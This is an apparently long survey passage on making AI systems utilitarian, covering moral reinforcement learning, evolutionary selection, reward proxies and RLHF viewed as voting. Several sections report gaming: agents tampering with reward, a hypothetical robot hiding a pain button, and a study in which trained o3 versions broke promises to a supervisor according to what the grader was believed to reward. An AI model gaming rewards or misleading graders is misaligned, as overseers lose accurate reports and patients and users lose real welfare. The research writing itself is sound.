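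Roff is more convincing about failures. Utilitarians have long had to deal with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give its user any pleasant experience in exchange for real life. Roff compares it to learning agents that tamper with their own inputs to get more reward. The comparison works for a hedonist who considers only his own life. A utilitarian robot, though, would have no reason to inflate its own reward, because a bigger number in its memory makes nobody better off unless the robot itself can enjoy it.

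Roff also writes that "the design of the reward is a normative choice", which concedes most of her critics' case, because a choice left to the designer isn't determined by the method. Her remedies include giving the agent several objectives, adding a constraint such as fairness, and letting it decide that it has "had enough" reward. These may well be wise, but they are for people who don't want a machine to maximise total welfare.

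### What utilitarian learners do

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gave Q-learning agents different moral rewards and had them play three social dilemma games in pairs. The selfish agent's reward was its own payoff, and the utilitarian agent's was the sum of both players' payoffs. A "deontological" agent lost 5 points for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, a "kindness" agent gained 5 each time it cooperated, and an "equality" agent earned more the closer the two payoffs were. Each pairing played 100 runs of 10,000 rounds in each game, and the agents could see only the previous round's moves.

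Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used the volunteer's dilemma, in which both players do very badly unless one of them makes a sacrifice, and the stag hunt, in which cooperation gives the highest payoff, but only if both players cooperate. Their prisoner's dilemma payoffs differed slightly from those above. The last column of the table gives the share of runs that ended with the utilitarian cooperating and a selfish partner defecting.

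| Game | Total if both cooperate | Total if one defects | Total if both defect | Selfish partner exploits the utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 4 | 100% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 8 | 7 | 2 | 56–57% |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 5 | 4 | At most 43% |

Two utilitarian agents always ended up cooperating in all three games. This shows, on a very small scale, that a machine can learn to act on a sum of payoffs without logic.

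The utilitarian agent lets itself be exploited because cooperating produces the higher total payoff. Against a player who always defects in the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating produces a total of 5 points and defecting produces 4. The agent gets only 1 of those 5 points, but under utilitarianism only the total matters. A more far-sighted utilitarian might still refuse to cooperate for a while, if that would teach the other player to cooperate and raise the total to 6. The selfish learners in this experiment settled on defecting against everyone.

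A plausible reward function can reward bad outcomes, as the equality agent's does. When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the agent receives the maximum reward even though both players do badly. Two equality agents ended half their prisoner's dilemma runs in mutual defection, although Tennant and colleagues found that they slowly learned to cooperate with longer training.

A table of estimates applies only to the game it was learned from, whereas a language model can read a description of a new game. The same team therefore went on to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further), using utilitarian and deontological rewards in repeated games. Some opponents followed a fixed strategy and others were learning. The team then tested the model on other games with payoff tables. *MoralReason* (2025), a later project that trains a model's moral reasoning as well as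 its choices, accepts that the training carried over to similar games. It objects that the training was long and that the test games were so similar to the training games that the result is weak evidence of anything more general.

In a harder test, *Pedagogical Games* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games that contained no moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments, but only when the training games were repeated public goods games whose complexity matched the model's ability. Games in which two players return each other's favours didn't work.

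In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which then grows and is shared equally. If there are four players and the pot doubles, a player who puts in 1 point gets back only half a point, but the group as a whole gains 1. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player would keep the point, while a player trying to maximize the group's total would contribute it. One possible reason for the difference in results is that a model can do well with a single partner by copying that partner's last move, which doesn't help in a group. A 35% reduction in harm is still some way from utilitarianism, because a model that did nothing would also cause little harm but would miss every chance to do good.

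Agents trained on games don't always learn what their trainers intended. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), language-model agents' payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4% after a curriculum of increasingly complex games. Letting agents send each other a single word worked far better, raising cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from 0% to 48.3%.

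### Selecting by fitness

An evolutionary algorithm needs no reward after each step. It starts with a population of candidate policies, often random ones, and lets each of them act. A fitness function gives each candidate a score, and the algorithm never works out which action produced the score. It discards candidates with low scores, copies those with high scores, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats the process for many generations.

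Designers can select for utilitarian behaviour by making fitness the total welfare of everyone a candidate affects, but they can easily select for something else by accident. Three pairs of candidates playing the prisoner's dilemma above illustrate this.

| Pair | Individual scores | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| A cooperator and a defector | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| Two defectors | 1 and 1 | 2 |

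The best individual is the defector who scored 4, so an algorithm that copies the best individual will fill the next generation with defectors, who then score 1 each. If the algorithm copies the best pair instead, the next generation will be cooperators, who score 3 each.

If a share *x* of a large population cooperates and partners meet at random, cooperators average 3*x* points and defectors average 1 + 3*x*. Defectors average 1 point more whatever the value of *x*, so selection by individual score drives cooperation out, even though both groups' average scores fall as cooperation declines.

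Cooperators can survive individual selection if they tend to meet each other. If each player meets its own kind with probability *r* and otherwise meets someone at random, cooperators come out ahead whenever *r* is more than one third. But finding one's own kind takes some skill. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents with different moral types hunt, share food and raise offspring. When the types are hidden, the agents have to infer them from each other's behavior and remember their conclusions.

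*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes a simulated world in which moral traits are inherited. A hundred agents live on an island without food. Every day they cross a bridge to look for some, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. A passer-by can attempt a rescue, but both may drown. Agents can also beg from each other. Each has a level of courage, generosity and honesty between −1 and +1, which determ(sic) whether it rescues, shares and tells the truth about where the food is. When an agent dies, a newcomer replaces it, usually with the average traits of two other agents, but one time in twenty with random traits.

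In one condition, the agents learned nothing during their lives, so only death and inheritance shaped their traits. After 1,000 days, average courage had fallen to −0.45 and average generosity to −0.28, because agents that risked their lives or gave away their food died sooner and left fewer offspring. In other conditions the agents also learned from a reward. These are the average death rates over ten repeats:

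| What shaped the agents' traits | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Inheritance alone | 2.45 |
| Inheritance and a selfish reward | 3.04 |
| Inheritance and a reward for praise from others | 2.22 |
| Inheritance and a mixture of selfish and selfless rewards | 1.84 |

Agents that sacrificed themselves too readily also died, so the mixture did better than either survival alone or pure selfishness. But nobody used the death rate as a fitness function. Stenseke notes that it can be measured only for the whole system and no agent can observe it. A utilitarian designer could run many such worlds and copy agents from the ones with the fewest deaths. Each score would require simulating an entire population, and it would not measure how well the survivors lived.

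In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean propose a more ambitious approach, in which an agent develops its moral dispositions through neural networks and evolutionary computation. Stenseke objects that the search would be impossibly large, that their definition of fitness is unclear, and that their only reported experiment uses networks to detect anomalies in moral data. The unclear definition matters most here, because designers must settle on a moral standard before evolution can select for it.

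### What a trained system aims at

A procedure can select for welfare without producing anything that aims at welfare. Natural selection favoured traits that led our ancestors to leave descendants, but people mostly want food, sex and company, and many use contraception. Training can produce a similar mismatch between what is rewarded and what an agent pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

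The same confusion can arise with the moral learners. In all three of Tennant and colleagues' games, cooperating gives the higher total whatever the other player does. A policy of "always cooperate" therefore earns a perfect utilitarian score without summing any payoffs, and the kindness agents, whose reward ignored payoffs, produced totals just as high as the utilitarians'. A game in which defecting can give the higher total would distinguish the two policies. For example, if a lone defector got 9 and the cooperator got 0, the total would be 9, against 6 for mutual cooperation. Facing a cooperator, an agent that had learned to maximise the total would defect, while one that had learned to cooperate would keep cooperating and produce 3 points less welfare each round.

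Defenders can reply that a utilitarian agent may follow rules of thumb, and that "always cooperate" is a good one for these games. This holds only while the machine's circumstances resemble its training. When they change, a system that has only a habit cannot work out a new answer, unlike one that represents welfare. Designers can reduce the risk by varying the training, for example by putting the coin in different places, but they have to think of the variations that matter.

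### Stand-ins for welfare

Training needs a number after each step or trial, and nobody can measure welfare that often, so designers have to use something they can measure. Suppose a hospital robot's reward falls by 1 for every point of pain that patients report, and ten patients each report 6 points. If the robot brings everyone's pain down to 4, the reported total falls from 60 to 40. If it instead moves the button for reporting pain out of seven patients' reach, the total falls to 18 even though nobody feels better.

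Roff observes that such a trick counts as cheating only by the designers' standards, since the instruction was to maximise reward and the trick does that. A careless entry in HERA's list of utilities can also lead to a bad decision, but HERA only compares a few options. A learning system tries huge numbers of behaviours and keeps whatever scores well, so it is more likely to find ones that score well without serving people's welfare. A better reward helps, and so does checking the results against something the reward doesn't include, such as what patients say when asked in person. Designers can also fit a reward to people's choices, which replaces a crude stand-in for welfare with a learned one.

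### People the reward leaves out

A reward that leaves someone out gives the agent no reason to avoid harming them. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 for every step, and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. A separate moral cost records harm to others, and designers can choose whether to include it in training. Under the "utility" standard, this cost depends on how many humans, animals and robots are harmed.

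The researchers trained agents on the task reward alone, on the task reward minus the moral cost, and on the task reward with a limit on the moral cost. They then scored each agent from 0 to 1 against the utility standard. The limit column shows the result for the better of two methods of enforcing the limit.

| Scenario | Task reward only | Random actions | Moral cost as a limit | Moral cost subtracted from reward |
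|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic lever case | 0.037 | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| A choice between pushing someone and pulling a lever | 0.163 | 0.249 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
| A more complex lever case | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.470 | 0.786 |

The agent trained only on the task did worse than one that acted at random, probably because each step towards the lever loses it a point and saving the people on the track earns it nothing. The random agent will sometimes pull the lever by accident. The other method for enforcing the limit scored below 0.05 in all three cases, so including the right quantity in training isn't enough unless the algorithm gives it real influence.

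The high scores in the last column are encouraging, but Rosen and colleagues trained and graded those agents on nearly the same quantity. The scores show that agents can learn concern for others from their reward, but not that this concern would extend to anyone the reward left out.

The utility standard isn't quite utilitarian either. It ranks humans above animals and animals above robots, and it sets the weights so that a noticeable improvement at one level outweighs everything below it. In the paper's example, the weights are 20,200 for humans, 200 for animals and 1 for robots. Harming one human out of a possible five then subtracts 4,040 points, while harming every animal present subtracts 200. A utilitarian might care more about one human than about one animal, but would not rule out that enough animals could outweigh a human.

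Another way to cover the omissions is to add a separate moral evaluation. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the morally important events in 25 text adventure games whose rewards ignore harm to others. They then used language models with some knowledge of everyday morality as an "artificial conscience" to guide the agents playing the games. The agents behaved better and played just as well. However, this conscience is based on common-sense morality, which often conflicts with maximizing total welfare.

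### Who deserves the credit

When each agent's reward is everyone's total welfare, an agent has difficulty learning how its own actions affect that reward, a problem that selfish rewards don't have. Suppose 100 robots work in a town, each can add 2 points to total welfare by helping, and each receives the total as its reward. If the other 99 each help at random half the time, the total varies by about 10 points regardless of what a given robot does. That robot would need roughly 200 rounds of helping and 200 of not helping before its own 2 points stood out. Selection by group total has a similar weakness, because a robot that doesn't help still gets copied if its group is successful.

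Designers can instead reward each robot with the difference between the actual total welfare and what the total would have been if that robot had done nothing. This removes the noise and still favours whatever raises total welfare. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so someone has to estimate it, usually in a simulation. This requires a model of causes and effects, which learning from reward seemed to make unnecessary.

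### Learning to please the grader

A system may also learn to aim for the score itself. Much of a modern language model's training uses graders, automated processes that score its output. In almost every exercise, doing what the designers want also earns a high score, so good behaviour in training doesn't show whether a model has learned to do what the designers want or what the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test whether a model acts on what its developers want or on what the grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles and reports. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other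 learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model acts on what its developers want, and the second should be if it acts on what the grader rewards.

They then gave the models a coding task that requires a certain tool, and had them promise a supervisor not to use it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the same work, give these rates of breaking the promise:

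| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it predicted the grader would reward. Even in trivial matters of coding style, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users or developers as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less. In another experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

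None of these models had a welfare reward, but the finding is directly relevant to any model that does. If a grader scores estimated welfare, a model may learn to produce actions that the grader will rate highly. It would look like a utilitarian as long as the estimates were accurate and the grader was present. If the grader could be misled, misleading it could raise the model's score. More training with the same grader might not help, because the model would already be getting top scores.

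A defender of this method can point out that the models had no safety training and that the effect varied from task to task, but Højmark and colleagues expect it to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models become better at recognising their situation. They recommend testing for it throughout training instead of waiting until release. Designers of a machine meant to be utilitarian could use the same approach. They could teach one copy that the grader favours an action that leaves people worse off, teach another that the grader disfavours it, and see whether the copies' choices depend on the grader or on people's welfare.

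## Learning welfare from people's choices

A hospital robot that moves the pain button out of reach has a bad reward because its designers had to write down a measure of welfare and chose the wrong one. Many researchers would rather have the machine infer what is good for people from their behavior and choices. People find it much easier to say which of two things they prefer than to explain what makes a life go well, and a system that learns from them may pick up things its designers would not have thought to list.

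Caspar Oesterheld argues for this approach in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, where he defends preference utilitarianism, the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. Critics often object that a utilitarian machine would do things nobody wants, like killing patients for their organs. Oesterheld replies that a machine that satisfies preferences won't do what nobody wants, unless weightier preferences are at stake. That exception could still allow the killing, because the people waiting for organs may want them very badly. The machine's designers need to define what a preference is, but they don't have to list everything people value.

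Kim and colleagues objected that no fact about what people prefer implies what anyone ought to do. A preference utilitarian can agree, because the designers still choose the principle of satisfying preferences and counting everyone's equally, and they use observation only to get the numbers.

### Oesterheld's definition of a preference

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to express all of preference utilitarianism mathematically. Economists usually start from a list of agents with a utility function for each, but a physical world contains only matter, with no markers showing which parts are agents. He therefore starts from a cellular automaton, a simple model world made of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. He calls any pattern in some of those cells a "structure".

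To find out what a structure *s* wants, he uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence:

**P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)**

Here *u* is a possible utility function. P(u) is its prior probability, which is higher for simpler goals. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen this structure. Suppose a small creature moves towards light, and we assume it wants either light or nothing, each with a prior probability of 0.5. If a designer who wanted light would choose such a creature with probability 0.09, and a designer with no goal would do so with probability 0.01, then the creature wants light with probability 0.9.

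A structure's welfare is the sum of its possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a creature has a 90% chance of wanting light and a 10% chance of wanting nothing. If a bright world has utility 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, the creature's welfare in that world is 9. Total welfare is the sum over every structure at every moment in the world's history. This includes rocks and random patterns, but they should mostly get constant utility functions, which don't affect any decision.

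The definition is as formal as anything the logicists have written, but it uses probability instead of an operator for "ought". Oesterheld says it is far from a working machine. The sums can be infinite, and the probabilities are partly subjective. He also sets aside the problem of comparing individuals' utilities, which arises because *u* and 2*u* describe the same preferences but count differently in a sum.

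Inverse reinforcement learning applies a similar idea on a practical scale. A program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make sense of it. If a commuter regularly walks past one café to reach another ten minutes further on, the program infers that she values the second café more than the ten minutes. Developers of language models mostly use a simpler kind of evidence, people's choices between two options.

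### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one.
2. A program fits a reward model, which gives each response a score, so that the scores predict the choices as well as possible.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

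The second step needs an assumption about how choices depend on utility. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that someone prefers *x* to *y* is:

**P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))**

If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% as the gap in favour of *x* grows. The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. When β is small, people choose almost at random, and when it is very large, they nearly always pick the option they prefer, even if the preference is slight.

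If everyone had the same utilities, a program with enough comparisons could estimate the gap in utility between two options from how often people chose one over the other. But people differ, and the standard method fits a single set of scores to everybody's choices as if one person had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user". The option the mythical user likes best may not give real people the most welfare.

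### Seventy people and thirty people

Suppose a hundred people must all live with either A or B. For seventy of them, A is worth 0.6 and B 0.4. For the other thirty, A is worth 0.1 and B 0.9. The average utility is 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, so a utilitarian would choose B. The table shows what a reward model would learn from their choices.

| | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| How often each of the seventy chooses A | 55% | 88% |
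| How often each of the thirty chooses B | 69% | 99.97% |
| How often A wins overall | 48% | 62% |
| Option with the higher reward | B | A |

The two columns differ only in how noisy people's choices are. Each of the thirty has four times as much at stake as each of the seventy, a utility gap of 0.8 compared with 0.2. But the seventy outnumber the thirty by 2.33 to 1, so B wins only if each of the thirty influences the data more than 2.33 times as much as each of the seventy.

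A person's influence is how far their choices depart from 50–50. When β is 1, each of the thirty has an influence of 19 percentage points and each of the seventy has 5, a ratio of nearly 4. When β is 10, the figures are 50 and 38, a ratio of only 1.3, because no one's choices can depart from 50–50 by more than 50 points. The result flips in favour of the seventy when β rises above about 4.2.

The noise in people's choices carries the information about how strongly they care. People with a weak preference sometimes pick the option they like less, and nothing else in the data shows that their preference is weak. Without noise, each choice counts only as a vote, and thirty people lose to seventy however much they have at stake. Making raters more consistent can therefore push the result away from the utilitarian one.

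When β is 1, A loses so narrowly that it would take roughly 2,000 comparisons to be fairly confident that it loses, but about 70 are enough to be equally confident of the wrong answer when β is 10.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

With more than two options, an RLHF reward model behaves like a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century. The rule ranks options by their Borda counts, where an option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the reward model produces exactly this ranking when it has unlimited data and no restriction on the scores.

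When the scores fit the data as well as they can, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation, which is old, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The people who built RLHF were trying to estimate a quantity and did not set out to run a vote.

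Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the grant to afford college.

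Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a different problem, that Borda favours options nobody likes much. In their example, three equally common types of reader want summaries of different lengths. The last row follows from the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
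| Utility for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but win the most comparisons. The margin is tiny, but a training procedure that strongly optimises for the highest score can turn it into a large change in behaviour.

The result also depends on how often each option appears in the data. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, with two types of user and three responses, the top-ranked response changes when the least valuable one goes from 2% of the options people see to 4%. Nobody's utilities change, and collecting more data doesn't help. They found something similar in a real survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The answer Borda ranked first was only the second or third choice of each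 political group, while the average of the groups' estimated utilities favoured a different answer. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed Borda's winner.

Another weakness of real reward models is that they can't score each response independently. They compute scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple models of this kind can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the lower-ranked one, which is a failure by almost any moral standard, including the utilitarian one.

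### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measured the damage with a quantity called distortion, which they adapted from the study of voting:

**distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves**

A method's distortion is the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the achievable welfare. If a system chooses A for the seventy and the thirty, it achieves a welfare of 0.45 when 0.55 was possible. The ratio is about 1.22, so the method's distortion is at least 1.22.

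The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β, and that comparisons are unlimited. It also considers one request at a time, with a fixed list of possible responses. Most of these assumptions make the learner's task easier, which makes the negative result more convincing.

The bad news is that no method can avoid distortion if it gets only one anonymous comparison from each person. For large numbers of options, the worst case is at least:

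**(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))**

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. For larger values it is very close to β/2.

Suppose β is 10 and there are many options. About 4.8% of people have utility 1 for one special option and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has utility 0 for the special option and 0.01 for each of the others. Every comparison between two options then comes out 50–50, because the few people with strong preferences balance the many with weak ones. The special option has five times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, so a learner can only guess which option is best.

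The factor of 5 comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. When the utility gap between two options is near zero, each extra 0.01 of utility raises an option's chance of being chosen by about 2.5 percentage points. The average increase over gaps from 0 to 1 is only 0.5 points. Weak preferences therefore get up to five times as much influence per unit of welfare as strong ones.

This limit applies to every procedure that starts from the same comparisons. Even a theorem prover with a correct statement of utilitarianism among its axioms couldn't find the special option, because it would lack information about people that reasoning can't supply.

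| Method | Distortion if the policy can change freely | Distortion if it must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The entries are approximations for large β. If the policy can change freely, RLHF always produces the response with the highest Borda count, so it has the same distortion as Borda. The right-hand column is closer to practice, because developers limit how far training can move the model. RLHF does worst in that column.

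An example with three responses and β = 10 shows how. One person in a thousand has utility 1 for response *b* and 0 for *a* and *c*. Everyone else has utility 1 for *c*, 0.1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Almost all the comparisons in the data are against *c*. Response *b* beats *c* about 10 times in 10,000, mostly because of the minority, while *a* beats *c* about 6 times in 10,000. So *b* gets a higher reward than *a*, although its average utility is about a hundred times lower. This does no harm if the model can answer *c*, but if the starting model hardly ever produces *c* and training may not move it far, the choice is between *a* and *b*, and RLHF picks *b*.

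Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward. It looks for a lottery over responses (a probability of giving each one) that no other permitted lottery would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion matches the lower bound exactly, however people's utilities are distributed and however the developers choose the pairs. If people pick a worthless option over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is about 2.34. Gölz and colleagues call this "quite reasonable" for a worst case, although a system could still lose more than half of the achievable welfare.

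But changing the voting rule doesn't restore the missing information. When β is 10, A beats B in 62% of comparisons across the seventy and the thirty, so Nash learning always chooses A, as RLHF does. This is consistent with Nash learning's guarantee, which allows a distortion of up to about 5 at β = 10, since choosing A here gives a ratio of only about 1.22.

### A more favourable verdict on RLHF

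*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, gives a more favorable assessment. It traces the exponential losses to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model tends to give. The mismatch is extreme in the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, because *c* dominates the comparisons but the model almost never gives it.

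One version of RLHF caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B measures the mismatch on a logarithmic scale. If there is no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the lowest any method can achieve. Developers can nearly eliminate the mismatch by having people compare responses from the model that is about to be trained.

This removes the most alarming result but not the basic one. The best possible distortion is still about β/2, and the case of the seventy and the thirty shows that welfare can be lost with only two options and no constraint. The follow-up's subtitle calls RLHF a decent utilitarian aligner, which is fair if "decent" means that it loses about as little welfare as any method could with such limited data.

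### Knowing who gave which answer

One remedy is to record which choices came from the seventy and which from the thirty, so that the learner can fit the Bradley-Terry formula to each group separately. With β = 10, the seventy's 88% win rate for A implies a gap of 0.2, and the thirty's 99.97% win rate for B implies a gap of 0.8. The average advantage of A is then 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.1, so the learner correctly picks B. This method needs a lot of data, since the thirty choose A only about once in 3,000 comparisons, and it assumes that a given gap produces the same amount of noise in everyone.

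Shirali and colleagues proved that nobody can learn average utility from anonymous comparisons, but found that even knowing that two answers came from the same person allows a partial correction. They also studied methods that train the policy directly on choices, without a separate reward model. Even with feedback from every type of user on every question, such a method can reliably find the right policy only if it discards all the questions on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average them, which takes more computing and storage.

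A system that knows who its users are can also give them different answers. If the seventy get A and the thirty get B, average utility rises to 0.69, which is higher than if everyone got the same option. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that does this for overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home, and showed that it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once.

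The researchers tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The learner saw one simulated choice per person, and the researchers used the ratings to measure welfare. For the group that did worst, average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which learns from the whole population. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning did worse than random choice for that group.

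Coffee suits this approach because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. But many decisions that matter to a utilitarian affect several people at once. If a town gets only one hospital, Ana, Ben and Cai all have to live with the same decision. Knowing who answered can then improve the estimate of total welfare, but it can't give everyone what they prefer.

### Asking how much people care

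Researchers can also collect evidence of intensity directly, most obviously by asking for ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if people report their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression recovers their average, which is what a utilitarian wants. But people may use the same scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 9.

Another source of information is how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. If β is 10, the model predicts that the thirty would decide in about a third of the time the seventy take. Weighting each choice according to its speed lets a learner estimate average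 utility correctly, even from one anonymous choice per person.

The method worked in simulations and on an existing dataset of choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. It assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so it could mistake a person's haste for a strong preference. Long responses also take more time to read, whatever the strength of the preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but the standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times. *ResponseRank* (2025) suggests two more signals of strength, which are how much raters agree with each other and whether they describe their preference as strong or weak.

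Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the greatest welfare, even when people's choices contain no noise. This seems to contradict the lower bound, but they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as cost and speed, and that researchers can ask about any trade-off between those features. Someone who cares mostly about cost will choose the cheaper option in nearly every trade-off, while someone who cares about both will choose the faster one more often. Varied questions therefore reveal the strength of people's preferences, as noise does in the Bradley-Terry model.

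The two results are consistent because Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size, so that everyone has, in effect, the same total concern to spread over the features. This rules out the populations behind the lower bound, where a few people care enormously and most hardly care at all. If that assumption is wrong, the method will find the wrong option and give no sign of the error.

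### When people answer strategically

All these remedies rely on honest answers, but people who know how the system works have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point this out for RLHF in general, and the example of the seventy and the thirty shows how easy it is. When β is 1 and everyone is honest, A wins 48% of comparisons and B gets the higher reward. If the seventy decide to choose A every time, A wins 79%. They only have to hide how little they care, not lie about which option they prefer. People can inflate ratings just as easily, or click quickly on purpose to make a weak preference look strong.

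Some rules give nobody a reason to do this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because the chosen person gets their favourite and nobody else's answer matters. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel. For the seventy and the thirty, it would choose A 70% of the time, giving an average utility of 0.48, compared with 0.55 for always choosing B.

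### What people choose and what is good for them

Even if a learner perfectly recovered the utilities that explain people's choices, these can differ from how well people's lives go. A smoker may choose another cigarette and wish she didn't. A patient may choose the more pleasant of two treatments without knowing that it doesn't work. A reader who prefers a chatbot's flattering answer to its accurate one may be worse off for getting the flattering answer.

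How much this matters depends on what welfare is. A preference utilitarian can look instead for what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly, but no list of actual choices records that. For a hedonist, choices are only a clue to how people will feel, and people often predict their own feelings badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrationality as one kind of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the data the model sees. Their method learns a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, so it can detect hidden context. It can't tell whether a wide range comes from real disagreement or from mistakes.

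The result also depends on what raters are asked. Suppose a researcher asks Ana, Ben and Cai which action is better and doesn't say for whom. Ben and Cai choose B because it is better for them. Ana would be better off with A, but she is kind and chooses B for the sake of the other two. All three now choose B, although A has the higher total welfare, by 11 to 10. Ben's and Cai's interests have been counted twice, through their own choices and through Ana's, and Ana's haven't been counted at all. A utilitarian system needs each person to report only their own welfare, but developers who ask which of two responses is better usually want a judgement of quality.

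### People who were never asked

The sums in this section include only people who gave answers, while utilitarianism counts everyone an action affects. If someone asks a chatbot to write fake reviews of a rival restaurant, a rater who judges replies only by their helpfulness may prefer one that does this well. The rival's owner isn't among the raters. Neither are babies, animals or people who haven't been born yet, and improving how a method combines choices won't include them.

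Developers try to cover some of these omissions by asking raters to consider harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons reward helpful responses and others reward refusing harmful requests. A single reward model trained on both kinds has to trade one aim against the other, and the balance depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the data contains. When they had the model score responses cautiously wherever the two aims conflicted, it was much less likely to favour responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safety training.

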